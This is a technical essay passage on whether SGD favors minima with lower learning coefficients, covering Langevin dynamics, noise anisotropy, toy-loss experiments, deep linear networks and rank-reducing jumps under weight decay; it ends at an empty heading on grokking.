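*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains why gradient noise moves the parameters in a consistent direction along a set of minima, even though the gradient there is zero and the noise averages to zero. If the minima are the floor of a valley, noise keeps pushing the parameters a little way up the sides, and gradient steps bring them back. Where the valley widens in one direction, those steps also move the parameters slightly toward the wider part. This happens on both sides of the valley, so the small movements add up instead of cancelling.

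With learning rate η, SGD needs about 1/η steps to settle into the valley, about 1/η² steps to drift a fixed distance along it, and generally at least exp(1/η) steps to jump to a separate basin. Ignoring constant factors, a learning rate of 0.01 gives 100, 10,000 and 10⁴³ steps. The view covers only minima within reach because jumps between basins take so long.

Li and colleagues prove that SGD converges to such a drift as η goes to zero, for any noise covariance. If the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction), the parameters wander randomly along the set of minima while drifting toward lower curvature. Label noise steadily decreases the trace of the Hessian, without the random wandering. But the proof requires the set of minima to be smooth and the Hessian to have the same rank M everywhere on it, which makes λ equal to M/2 at every point. So they prove an attraction to broad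 minima among minima of equal λ, which the commenter had already granted. At a crossing the rank drops, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Two crossing lines

Martin Larsson took up the excluded case in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. His process is

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where V is a loss with minimum zero, B is Brownian motion and β is 1/η. The noise is isotropic, and one unit of time corresponds to 1/η² steps of training.

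Take V = x₁⁴x₂², which is the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴ with the coordinates swapped. The line x₂ = 0 has λ = 1/2 away from the crossing, and the line x₁ = 0 has λ = 1/4, including at the crossing. Suppose training has reached the line x₂ = 0 at distance x₀ from the crossing. The coordinate x₂ fluctuates quickly and x₁ moves slowly, so one can treat x₁ as fixed and average over x₂:

- At fixed x₁, x₂ has a density proportional to exp(−βx₁⁴x₂²), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2βx₁⁴).
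- The force on x₁ is −4βx₁³x₂².
- Replacing x₂² by its average gives a force of −2/x₁.

The slow motion is therefore

dX₁ ≈ −(2/X₁) dt + √2 dB₁

The drift toward the crossing doesn't depend on β, and it grows without bound as x₁ approaches zero. Per unit of time, the drift lowers the squared distance from the crossing by 4 and the noise raises it by 2, so a path starting at distance x₀ reaches the crossing after x₀²/2 units of time on average, or x₀²/(2η²) steps at learning rate η. From a distance of 1, that is 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 500,000 at 0.001.

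The path then continues along the line x₁ = 0, where the same calculation gives a drift of only −1/(2x₂), too weak to hold the path at the crossing. The path can move away in either direction and return to the crossing many times, but in the limit of small η it never goes back to the line with λ = 1/2. This is because the region of nearly zero loss has more volume around x₁ = 0, where it is wider by a factor of about β^(1/4). At a learning rate of 0.01 that factor is only about three, so in practice some paths should go back.

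In this family of examples, the strength of the pull is the ratio of the two λ values, here 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2. For the commenters' loss the ratio is 1, and the drift of −1/x₁ exactly balances the spreading from the noise. Every path still reaches the crossing and stops there. Half arrive within 0.36x₀² units of time, but a few take so long that the average arrival time is infinite. A difference in multiplicity alone therefore attracts paths more weakly than a difference in λ.

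### The general theorem

The averaging argument is a heuristic, and the zero-loss set of a general analytic function can be much more complicated than two lines. Larsson divides it into strata and calls one stratum deeper than another if its λ is lower, or if λ is the same and m is higher. Instead of following the process directly, he studies its Dirichlet form. For two smooth functions f and g of the parameters, this is

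E(f, g) = ∫ ∇f · ∇g · exp(−βV) dx

When f = g, the integral measures how strongly f fluctuates as the parameters move, with almost all the weight on low-loss settings. The integral's values for all functions, together with that weighting, determine the process.

The theorem applies to one stratum at a time, using functions that vary only along the stratum and are zero near any deeper one. Larsson multiplies the form by β^λ · (log β)^(1−m), which cancels the shrinkage in the volume law, and proves that the rescaled form converges as β grows. The limit is also a Dirichlet form, and its random process moves continuously along the stratum until it reaches either the edge of the region under study or a deeper stratum, the only ways it can leave. This suggests that training descends from stratum to stratum until it reaches the deepest one connected to its starting point.

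Within a stratum λ is constant, so it can't steer the motion there. The process drifts toward points with a larger volume of nearly optimal parameters around them, which means a larger constant c in the volume law. Close to a deeper stratum, c typically grows without bound, as it does near the crossing of the two lines. Farther away, c can vary in any way. Suppose we divide the example loss by (1 + x₁²)⁴. Both lines keep their λ, but the valley around x₂ = 0 is now narrowest at x₁ = 1 and widens beyond it. In the limit of small η, a path that starts at x₁ = 3 drifts outward and has about a 60% chance of never reaching the crossing. Weight decay would bring it back by adding a pull along the stratum toward smaller weights, and Larsson shows that the theorem still holds with this addition.

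Larsson doesn't show that the process itself converges to the limit, or that the motions on separate strata join into a single process. He expects the limiting weight to be infinite near every deeper stratum but hasn't proved it. The theorem doesn't cover non-analytic activations such as ReLU, and its limiting process cannot jump between disconnected minima. The theorem also concerns the loss on a fixed dataset as the learning rate shrinks, while Watanabe's result concerns the population loss as the dataset grows, and nobody has rigorously connected the two. The number of examples doesn't appear in the theorem, so even a complete proof would support the preference claim but not the scaling claim.

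### Noise that fades where the loss is flat

The assumption of isotropic noise is the hardest to defend. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes SGD's noise as extremely anisotropic and concludes that simple thermal relaxation is generally a poor description of training. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that within a fully connected layer, the noise variance in a direction scales roughly as the curvature in that direction raised to a power between 1 and 2. The power was about 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. A direction with 100 times less curvature than another would therefore have roughly 100 to 10,000 times less noise variance. Larsson says his methods don't cover noise whose covariance equals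 the Hessian, a case he considers of particular interest.

Such noise can still push training toward a crossing, but training slows down as it gets close. In the two-line example, the curvature across x₂ = 0 is proportional to x₁⁴, so the noise fades as x₁ shrinks, and the fluctuations in x₂ no longer grow as the valley widens. The formula that Li and colleagues derive for label noise then gives a drift proportional to −x₁³, whereas isotropic noise gives −2/x₁. Under label noise, the distance to the crossing eventually shrinks only as one over the square root of time, while under isotropic noise training speeds up as it approaches and arrives in finite time.

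The commenters' example has an exact answer for SGD. Let g be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product θ₁θ₂. One step subtracts ηgθ₂ from θ₁ and ηgθ₁ from θ₂, which multiplies θ₁² − θ₂² by exactly 1 − η²g². Gradient flow, the limit of noiseless training with tiny steps, conserves this quantity. On either axis, its size is the squared distance from the crossing, so any noise that keeps g away from zero brings SGD closer to the crossing. With squared error, inputs and label noise of variance 1, a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01, the squared distance halves about every 35,000 steps. If the labels have no noise, g is zero everywhere on the axes and SGD stays at the point it reached. The mechanism that the commenter asked for exists in this case, but it requires persistent noise and a long run.

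In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a broad class of continuous symmetries, gradient noise moves the parameters systematically along the degenerate direction. One such symmetry multiplies θ₁ by a constant and divides θ₂ by the same constant. Points connected by a smooth, invertible symmetry have the same λ and m, so moving between them changes neither. In the example, only the crossing has a higher m.

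Fading noise can attract training for another reason. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies invariant sets, which are sets of parameters that SGD can never leave once it enters. If an activation function is zero at zero and all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, every batch gives that unit a zero gradient, so the unit stays off. Two hidden units with identical weights likewise stay identical. Both cases correspond to a smaller network inside the larger one.

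Near an invariant set the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from the set, so each step multiplies the distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average distance doesn't change, but one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the original distance, so a typical run approaches the set. In one dimension, with the set at θ = 0, Chen, Kunin and colleagues prove that the set attracts if

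L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and does not attract if the sum is negative. Here L″ is the curvature of the loss, and D is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the loss is flat to second order, any positive D″ is enough.

This result bears directly on the objection in the case of a hidden unit that the task doesn't need. When the unit's incoming weight w and outgoing weight a are small, it contributes roughly a·w·x to the output, so the loss near zero has the form a²w², and the invariant set is the crossing, where both weights are zero. Chen, Kunin and colleagues observed units vanishing or becoming duplicates in trained deep networks, but they did not measure λ. The condition can also hold where L″ is negative, so that SGD collapses onto a saddle or a local maximum of the training loss. SGD is then favoring a simpler network over a lower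 loss, which doesn't show what it prefers at equal loss. The effect at such saddles and maxima also depends on the step size. According to *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026), as the step size shrinks with the other coefficients fixed, the average curvature alone again determines stability.

### Experiments on one- and two-parameter losses

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer (2024) ran SGD on losses simple enough to plot. The models output Q(w)·x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The inputs are Gaussian and the targets are pure Gaussian noise, so the expected loss is Q(w)² up to constants and the label noise never goes away. In every case the minima have equal loss, and the posterior concentrates at the more degenerate one as the dataset grows.

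| Loss | Less degenerate minima | More degenerate minimum | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | −w₀, λ = 1/2 | w₀, λ = 1/4 | Almost all runs ended near w₀ |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | −w₀, λ = 1/4 | w₀, λ = 1/6 | Runs that began in the basin of −w₀ stayed there |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | Line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/2 | Origin, λ = 1/3 | Runs moved slowly along the line toward the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | Line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/4, m = 1 | Origin, λ = 1/4, m = 2 | Runs stayed spread along the line |

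For the loss (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴, Corlouer started 10,000 runs uniformly between the two minima, with w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. Within 500 steps nearly all had crossed the barrier to the degenerate minimum at w₀, and the fraction left at the other minimum fell exponentially. This matches the posterior's preference, but probably has little to do with the learning coefficient λ. Escapes required a learning rate above about 0.007 and a w₀ above about 1.6, and λ is the same for every w₀. The curvature at −w₀, however, grows with w₀, and equals 32w₀⁴ if the loss is exactly the polynomial above. Even without noise, gradient descent with learning rate η moves away from a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature at −w₀ exceeds this limit when w₀ is above 1.58.

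Corlouer's own explanation is that an unusual batch pushes a run far up the steep side, and the large gradient there carries it over the barrier. Either way, sharpness causes the escape, which also fits his findings that batch size mattered much less than sharpness or learning rate and that escapes became easier even as the barrier grew higher.

The loss (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ removes that sharpness, since both minima are degenerate. No run moved from the minimum at −w₀ (λ = 1/4) to the one at w₀ (λ = 1/6) in the time Corlouer trained, with or without momentum. More runs ended at w₀, but only because more began in its basin. The barrier is at −0.2w₀, so 60% of starting points spread evenly between the minima would lie in that basin. Counting endpoints would therefore show a preference for lower λ even if no run moved between the minima.

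The two-parameter losses have no barrier between the line and the origin, so they test the drift more directly. For the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², Corlouer started 1,000 runs on the line and trained them for 5,000 steps. The loss curves upward on either side of the line, and each batch pushes the parameters off it. From there, the average gradient step moves them partly toward the origin, so the runs zigzag inward. They slowed down near the origin and did not reach it. The label-noise formula predicts this, because it again gives a speed proportional to the cube of the distance from the origin. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, moving from distance 1 to 0.5 would take on the order of 100,000 steps. After 5,000 steps the distribution of runs did not match the posterior, although Corlouer conjectures that both end up entirely at the origin.

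With (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, the gradient of Q vanishes on the line, so every batch gradient vanishes there too. SGD approached the line and then stopped moving along it, again in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. The posterior for 5,000 examples, by contrast, was visibly concentrated near the origin. By the volume law, λ is 1/4 both on the line and at the origin, and only m differs. The experiment therefore tests a much weaker preference than one for a lower learning coefficient, although Corlouer presents the result as a failure to reach a point with a different coefficient. Under Larsson's isotropic noise, the same loss gives a drift of −1/w₂ and absorption at the origin, so the difference arises because SGD's noise vanishes on the line. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) likewise cites work by Corlouer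 and Macé for the claim that SGD's noise has a slowing effect that is absent from Langevin dynamics.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to networks. Corlouer derives the proportionality between noise and Hessian only for models that are linear in the input, and warns that networks have far more dimensions and usually stop training before they converge. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) finds that near a critical point the spread of SGD along almost flat directions keeps growing roughly in proportion to time, so SGD still moves along them. SGD can also settle slowly when noise persists at the minimum. For this case, *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) proves that the effect of SGD's starting point fades within about 1/η steps for a quadratic loss, but for a quartic loss it proves only an upper bound of about 1/η³ steps. Balancing the noise against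 the weaker pull of a quartic loss suggests about 1/η^1.5 steps, which at η = 0.01 means roughly 1,000 steps instead of 100.

### Being slow to leave is different from being preferred

"Sticky" describes how slowly SGD leaves a degenerate point. SGD need not accumulate at the most degenerate points, even though they are the hardest to leave, because a run has to reach them first, and the minimum it comes from may also be sticky.

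Suppose minimum A has a lower λ than minimum B and the same loss. At each step, a run at B has a one-in-a-million chance of moving to A, and a run at A has a one-in-a-billion chance of moving to B. Eventually 99.9% of runs will be at A. But after 10,000 steps, only about 1% of the runs that began at B have moved, so the split between A and B still depends mostly on where the runs started. If leaving B also becomes harder, the eventual share at A may not change much, but it will take longer to reach. In a large network nearly every minimum is degenerate, so the difficulty of leaving degenerate minima mostly keeps a run near the first minima it reaches, unless something else moves it.

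Evidence that SGD prefers a lower learning coefficient λ has to come from movement between minima. SGD moves toward a lower λ at equal loss, without being driven by an unstable sharp minimum, on only one of Corlouer's four losses, (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁². A stronger test in a network would start some runs at a minimum with high λ and others at one with low λ, with matched losses and a path of equal loss between the two minima. Training would then continue at a fixed noise level while the experimenter counted moves in each direction.

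## The view that initialization decides, and deep linear networks as its clearest case

Noise moves training toward lower λ only if the noise persists at the minimum and the run is long enough. Many runs meet neither condition, so where they end depends on the starting weights and on optimizer settings such as the learning rate. On this view, λ is a by-product of where training began. Deep linear networks are the clearest example, because in small ones both the endpoint and its λ can be calculated exactly.

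A deep linear network with N layers computes

f(x) = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x

where each W is a matrix of weights. A single matrix could represent the same function, but many choices of the separate matrices give the same product. The loss therefore has connected sets of minima. It also has saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) works out the smallest case, in which two numbers v and w must multiply to 1. The minima form the hyperbola vw = 1, and the origin is a saddle.

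### What gradient flow conserves

Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that a linear transformation has given them unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Levine writes gradient flow (noiseless training with tiny steps), up to a choice of time unit, as

dW_ℓ/dt = (W_N ⋯ W_(ℓ+1))ᵀ (Σ − W_N ⋯ W₁) (W_(ℓ−1) ⋯ W₁)ᵀ

where Σ is the matrix of correlations between targets and inputs, and an empty product counts as the identity. A conserved quantity follows in three steps:

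- Multiply the equation for W_(ℓ+1) on the left by W_(ℓ+1)ᵀ, and the equation for W_ℓ on the right by W_ℓᵀ.
- Both right-hand sides are now (W_N ⋯ W_(ℓ+1))ᵀ (Σ − W_N ⋯ W₁) (W_ℓ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ, so the left-hand sides are equal too.
- Add each left-hand side to its own transpose. The result is that W_(ℓ+1)ᵀW_(ℓ+1) and W_ℓW_ℓᵀ change at the same rate.

Their difference therefore keeps its initial value throughout training:

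D_ℓ = W_(ℓ+1)ᵀW_(ℓ+1) − W_ℓW_ℓᵀ

The two terms are Gram matrices, which are tables of inner products between weight vectors. For a hidden layer with h units, D_ℓ contains h(h+1)/2 separate conserved numbers. The derivation assumes only that the loss depends on the product of the matrices, so it also holds for other losses and for unwhitened inputs.

### One hidden unit and three inputs

Consider a network that outputs u(v·x), where u is a number and v is a vector in three dimensions. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the training of this model exactly for any number of inputs. Let the inputs be whitened and the target zero. The loss, taken as half the mean squared error, is then ½u²|v|², which is zero on two sets:

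- If u = 0, v can take any value. Away from the origin, the loss curves upward only in the direction of u, so λ = 1/2.
- If v = 0, u can take any value. Away from the origin, the loss curves upward in all three directions of v, so λ = 3/2.

The sets meet at the origin, where λ is 1/2 and m is 1. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = −u|v|² and dv/dt = −u²v

so u² and |v|² both fall at the rate 2u²|v|², and u² − |v|² stays constant. Whichever of |u| and |v| starts smaller reaches zero, and the other keeps what is left.

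One run starts at (u, |v|) = (2, 1) and another at (1, 2). Both start with a loss of 2 and end with a loss of 0. In the run from (2, 1), u² − |v|² stays at 3, so it ends at |u| = √3 and v = 0, where λ = 3/2. In the run from (1, 2), it stays at −3, so the run ends at u = 0 and |v| = √3, where λ = 1/2. Each run's endpoint depends on where it started, not on which minimum has the lower λ.

If all four weights start as independent standard Gaussians, u² exceeds |v|² with probability 1/2 − 1/π, so about 18% of runs end at the higher λ, whatever the number of examples n. In the posterior, however, the share of the set v = 0 away from the origin falls roughly as 1/n, because the two values of λ differ by 1. If we weight each setting by a standard Gaussian prior times exp(−n × loss), the settings near v = 0 with |u| above 1 have a posterior share of about 0.16/n, or 0.016% at n = 1,000. Gradient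 flow ends there in 8.8% of runs for every n.

Counting endpoints would still show a preference for lower λ, since 82% of runs reach it, but that number depends on how the weights are drawn. A common practice is to divide each weight's variance by the number of inputs to its unit. Here that shrinks v, and 39% of runs then end at the higher λ. If u instead has a standard deviation of 3 while v stays standard, 60% of runs end there, which reverses the apparent preference.

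Optimizer settings can also reverse the outcome. Kunin and colleagues found that when the two layers have separate learning rates, η_u for u and η_v for v, the conserved quantity is η_v u² − η_u|v|². If η_v is five times η_u, this quantity is 5 − 4 = 1 in units of η_u for a run starting from (1, 2). Because it is positive, the run ends at v = 0, where λ = 3/2. With equal learning rates, the same start led to λ = 1/2.

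With a nonzero target, every minimum of this model has λ = 3/2, but initialization still matters. Kunin and colleagues studied the case where several functions fit the data perfectly. They proved that the conserved quantity controls a trade-off between finding the function with the smallest weights and keeping the direction in which the network started. If the targets are not all zero, those solutions also share a single λ, so initialization can decide which function the network learns without any difference in λ.

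### What label noise changes

SGD takes steps of finite size, and this lets u² − |v|² change. Suppose each step uses one example with prediction error e = u(v·x) − y. The step subtracts ηe(v·x) from u and ηeux from v. The terms proportional to η cancel in the difference of squares, leaving exactly

change in u² − |v|² = η²e²[(v·x)² − u²|x|²]

If fresh noise of variance σ² is added to the label at every step, the error where v = 0 is pure label noise. The bracket there averages −3u² because |x|² averages 3, so u² decays at about 3η²σ² per step. Where u = 0, the bracket averages |v|², and |v|² decays at about η²σ² per step. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, u² halves in about 2,300 steps and |v|² in about 6,900. Batches of 20 make both half-lives 20 times as long.

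Runs on both sets of minima therefore shrink toward the origin, where λ is 1/2. A run that starts on the set v = 0 moves toward this lower λ at equal expected loss, three times as fast as a run on the set u = 0. But its λ stays at 3/2 throughout the approach. Starting from |u| = √3, it still has |u| = 1.2 after one half-life, and u² takes about 18,000 steps to shrink to the size of the random fluctuations in |v|².

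In this example, the trace of the Hessian determines the decay rate, as in the label-noise result of Li and colleagues. The rate happens to equal 2λη²σ², but λ does not control it, since doubling the scale of the inputs would make both decays four times as fast without changing λ.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) gives the general rule for any loss that stays the same when one group of weights is multiplied by a positive constant and another is divided by it. Without weight decay, SGD changes the difference between the two groups' squared norms until the gradient noise in each is equal. In the example, label noise gives v a total gradient variance of 3σ²u² and u a variance of σ²|v|², so the two variances are equal when |v|² = 3u². Since |v| is then larger than |u|, gradient flow would finish at the lower λ if the noise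 were switched off at that point.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda also trained the earlier two-parameter model θ₁θ₂x, with targets equal to x plus noise. SGD again reduced θ₁² − θ₂² to zero, but under gradient descent with added isotropic noise it wandered without limit. This clearly shows that SGD's noise pushes the parameters in a particular direction. It doesn't show that SGD prefers low λ, because every minimum of this model has λ = 1/2.

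Without label noise, the parameters don't move along either set of minima. Finite steps still change u² − |v|² on the way there, but the total change is of order η, which at a small learning rate is too small to alter the result of either run above. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) also finds that when gradient descent uses a step size below the point where training becomes unstable, the imbalance between layers stops changing without noise and shrinks on average under persistent label noise.

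Initialization therefore decides which solution this network reaches if training is noiseless or stops early, but not if label noise persists for tens of thousands of steps. Neither case supports the scaling claim, because the conserved quantity and the decay rates don't depend on the number of examples. A larger dataset wouldn't make the lower λ more likely.

### Exact coefficients in larger networks

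For larger networks, Miki Aoyagi derived the lowest λ on the whole set of minima in 2024. Hitchcock and Hoogland restate the result for layers of any width. If all N layers have width d and the target matrix has rank r (r independent directions in its output), the formula reduces to

lowest λ = rd − r²/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N)

where a is a whole number between 1 and N that depends on d − r. The last term is at most N/16 and is zero when N divides d − r. The table gives values for width 100.

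| Layers | Half the number of parameters | Lowest λ, target of rank 10 | Lowest λ, target of rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 3,380 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 3,177.5 | 5,000 |

For a low-rank target, adding layers lowers λ even as the number of parameters grows. For a full-rank target, every layer must be invertible, and all minima have the same λ of 5,000. More generally, minima can differ in λ only if every layer is wider than the target's rank.

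The formula gives only the lowest λ, and answering the question about SGD also requires λ at the other minima. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, studied the set of all matrices that multiply to a given product. This set can consist of several pieces of different dimension. They found the codimension C of the largest pieces, which is the number of independent conditions the weights must satisfy there, and proved that λ is C/2 when the product is zero. For the network with one hidden unit, the set has two pieces, u = 0, which imposes one condition, and v = 0, which imposes three. So C = 1, and the lowest λ is 1/2.

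They also proved that C doesn't depend on the order of the layer widths. The widths in the example are 3, 1 and 1. Reordering them as 1, 3 and 1 gives a network with one input, three hidden units and output (u·v)x. Its lowest λ is again 1/2, but its minima form a single piece and all have that value. So reordering the widths doesn't change the lowest λ, but it can change whether there are minima with a higher λ.

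A two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and a target of rank r has λ = d²/2 at every minimum if it has at least 2d − r hidden units. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a target of rank 10, for example, 190 hidden units are enough. SGD can't show a preference for low λ in such a network, however it is initialized.

In networks where λ does vary, it depends on the ranks of the layers and of their partial products. Hitchcock and Hoogland state that, for equal widths, λ is lowest when every layer and every product of consecutive layers has rank r, the smallest rank that fits the target. For other minima, they calculate λ by solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited them to networks of about 10,000 parameters.

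Two layers of width h with a zero target show how initialization fixes these ranks. At a minimum W₂W₁ = 0, so W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ act on perpendicular subspaces. The number p of positive eigenvalues of D = W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is then the rank of W₂, and the number of negative eigenvalues is the rank of W₁. If D has no zero eigenvalues,

λ = ½(h² − hp + p²)

Since gradient flow conserves D, the starting weights determine λ. With h = 10, λ is 37.5 if p = 5, 38 if p is 4 or 6, and 50 if p is 0 or 10. Gaussian weights of equal scale in both layers usually give a p close to 5, so gradient flow usually ends at or near the lowest λ without any mechanism that favors it. If W₂ starts so large that all ten eigenvalues of D are positive, gradient flow always ends at λ = 50. At 10,000 examples, leaving constants aside, the posterior would give that result 10,000^12.5, or 10⁵⁰, times less weight than one with λ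 = 37.5.

The experiments that test λ̂ on deep linear networks don't measure whether SGD prefers minima with a lower λ. Even Lau and colleagues, who estimated λ at minima that SGD had found, compared their estimates with Aoyagi's value and not with λ at other minima of the same loss. A test of SGD's preference would not need the estimator, since one could calculate λ exactly from the ranks of the trained matrices.

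Such a test may not carry over to other networks. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because λ is always half the number of independent conditions at a minimum. In general, that is only an upper bound. The earlier example w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4 on a line defined by a single condition, where the bound is 1/2. Deep linear networks have no degeneracy of this kind, so testing on them can't show whether SGD prefers it.

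### Small and large starting weights

The overall size of the starting weights also matters. Levine describes the solution that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found for networks whose starting weights line up with the singular vectors of Σ. The network then learns each singular value separately. With two layers in balance, the learned strength a of a singular value s follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. If a starts at one millionth, it reaches half its final value after about 3.6τ for s = 2 and after 6.9τ for s = 1. Each rise takes a time of order τ/s, while the wait before it grows with the logarithm of one over the starting value. So when the weights start very small and the singular values are well separated, the network learns them one at a time, largest first. In between, the loss stays on a plateau near a saddle, and the rank of the product rises by one with each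 drop.

Balanced starting weights lead to low λ without any noise. If D is exactly zero for every pair of adjacent layers, all layers have the same singular values and their singular vectors are aligned. Once the network fits a target of rank r, every layer and every partial product therefore has rank r. When the layers have equal widths, this is the condition for the lowest λ.

Small random weights are only approximately balanced. In the example with one hidden unit, a run from (0.02, 0.01) conserves u² − |v|² = 0.0003 and ends at v = 0 with |u| = 0.017. The exact λ there is 3/2, the same as if both weights had started 100 times larger. But with n = 10,000 examples, the settings within 1/n of the minimal loss extend to |v| = 0.8, much farther than the endpoint's distance of 0.017 from the origin. The volume of these settings around the endpoint is therefore about the same as around the origin,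 where λ is 1/2. Small starting weights bring training so close to this very degenerate point that the difference in exact λ has almost no practical effect at this n.

Larger starting weights preserve more of the initial imbalance, and with it the excess rank of individual layers. In very wide networks, large weights also lead to lazy training, in which the network fits the data but behaves almost like a model that is linear in its parameters. Kunin and colleagues show that the relative size of the layers' starting weights matters as well as their overall size. In their linear networks, features are learned rapidly only when the layers start in balance. But a two-layer network wide enough for lazy training may well have more than 2d − r hidden units, in which case lazy training and feature learning end at solutions with the same λ.

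### Jumps from high rank to low rank

Weight decay removes the memory of the start. It makes D shrink exponentially, so with enough training the layers come into balance wherever they began. It can also create separate minima of different rank. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) shows that, for suitably aligned data, each singular value σ that the N layers share has its own loss,

Aσ^(2N) − 2Bσ^N + γNσ²

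where A and B come from the data and γ is the strength of weight decay. With two layers there is one minimum. With three layers, σ = 0 is always a local minimum, because near zero the weight decay term outweighs the others, and for weak enough decay there is a minimum at a positive σ too. If A = B = 1 and γ = 0.1, a singular value below about 0.1 shrinks to zero, while a larger one settles near 0.96.

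Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied what SGD does among such minima in matrix completion, where a network of at least three layers has to reproduce the known entries of a matrix and fill in the missing ones. For each rank r, they define a region that contains all minima of rank r or less and none of higher rank. They prove that, for weak enough weight decay and a small enough learning rate, SGD never leaves this region once inside. If r is at least 1, SGD also eventually enters the region from any starting point. SGD can therefore jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but it can't return.

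The proof relies on an unlikely run of samples. If SGD happens to draw known entries from the same r columns for long enough, weight decay shrinks the weights for all other columns almost to zero. The data can't restore them, because their gradient is tiny when the singular values are tiny. The proof shows that the chance of this is at least (r/k)^T, where k is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is of order 1/(γη), up to logarithms. Wang and Jacot admit that the average waiting time "can easily be absurdly large". The proof also assumes sampling with replacement, whereas in practice SGD usually shuffles the dataset and uses each sample once per pass.

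Jumps did occur in a small experiment. A three-layer network with 100 hidden units per layer was trained to complete a 2×2 matrix, using γ = 0.1 and η = 0.2 after a short warm-up. Around step 2,000 its output fell from rank two to rank one. Continuing training with weaker decay and a lower learning rate recovered the missing entry from points after the jump, but not from points before it. In a separate comparison, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while all five four-layer networks did. With these settings, T is around 50 and the proven chance of a jump is of order 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵, per attempt, so the observed jump must have happened by a more likely route than the one in the proof.

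Wang and Jacot point out that this result contradicts the view that SGD behaves like Langevin dynamics. Langevin noise allows jumps in both directions and favors minima with lower loss. In their theorem, SGD jumps only from higher to lower rank, even when this increases the loss. Since the theorem applies to r = 1, SGD will eventually reach rank one or zero even if the data require rank five. Wang and Jacot therefore recommend training long enough to reduce the rank, but not so long that the rank falls too low.

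This theorem is weaker evidence about λ because SGD moves to a lower-rank solution that fits the data worse, so the theorem doesn't compare minima of equal loss. A lower rank also doesn't always mean a lower λ. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has three known entries, all nonzero, and the loss excludes weight decay, a rank-one fit and a rank-two fit both have λ = 3/2. This is because, at either fit, small changes to the weights can vary the three known entries independently. A jump between the two fits changes the prediction for the missing entry without changing λ.

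### Opposing staircases

"Opposing staircases", an open problem in Levine's list from September 2026, would connect the saddles of deep linear networks to Watanabe's theory. The loss falls in steps as gradient flow moves from plateau to plateau. The conjecture is that a suitable version of λ rises in steps at the same time, so that training moves to solutions that fit better but are more complex, as the posterior does when n grows.

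Defining that version of λ is part of the problem. At a saddle, some nearby settings have a lower loss, so the volume of settings with loss at most ε above the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero with ε. Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent that describes how fast the volume of nearby settings with loss within ε of the saddle's, above or below, shrinks with ε. He asks others to calculate this exponent in deep linear networks and to prove or refute that it rises. As a first check, he proposes running the estimator of Lau and colleagues along a simulated staircase, although λ̂ can be negative at a saddle.

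Levine's candidate doesn't produce a staircase in two-layer networks. One example is the loss ½(s − uv)², where u and v are numbers and s is positive. Near the saddle at the origin, the loss differs from its value there by about suv. The area where |suv| is below ε shrinks as ε · log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minima, where uv = s, the exponent falls to 1/2 instead of rising. In wider two-layer networks, the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others at every saddle on the staircase, so the exponent is 1 at all of them and can change only at the last step.

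Another definition, which fits the conjecture better, replaces the target with its best rank-k approximation at the plateau where the network has learned k singular values. The plateau then becomes a minimum, and Aoyagi's formula applies with r = k. For two layers of width 4 and a target of rank 4, the lowest λ rises from 6 to 7, 7.5 and 8 as k goes from 0 to 3, and stays at 8 for k = 4. The weakness of this definition is that changing the target removes the descent directions that make the point a saddle.

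Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle the choice between minima of equal loss, because each plateau has a different loss. On the staircase, λ rises as the loss falls. The choice between equal-loss minima arises only after the last drop. The minimum that gradient flow reaches then depends on the conserved matrices D, which SGD can change only through finite steps, noise or weight decay.

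## Grokking in modular arithmetic: does training move to a lower coefficient?

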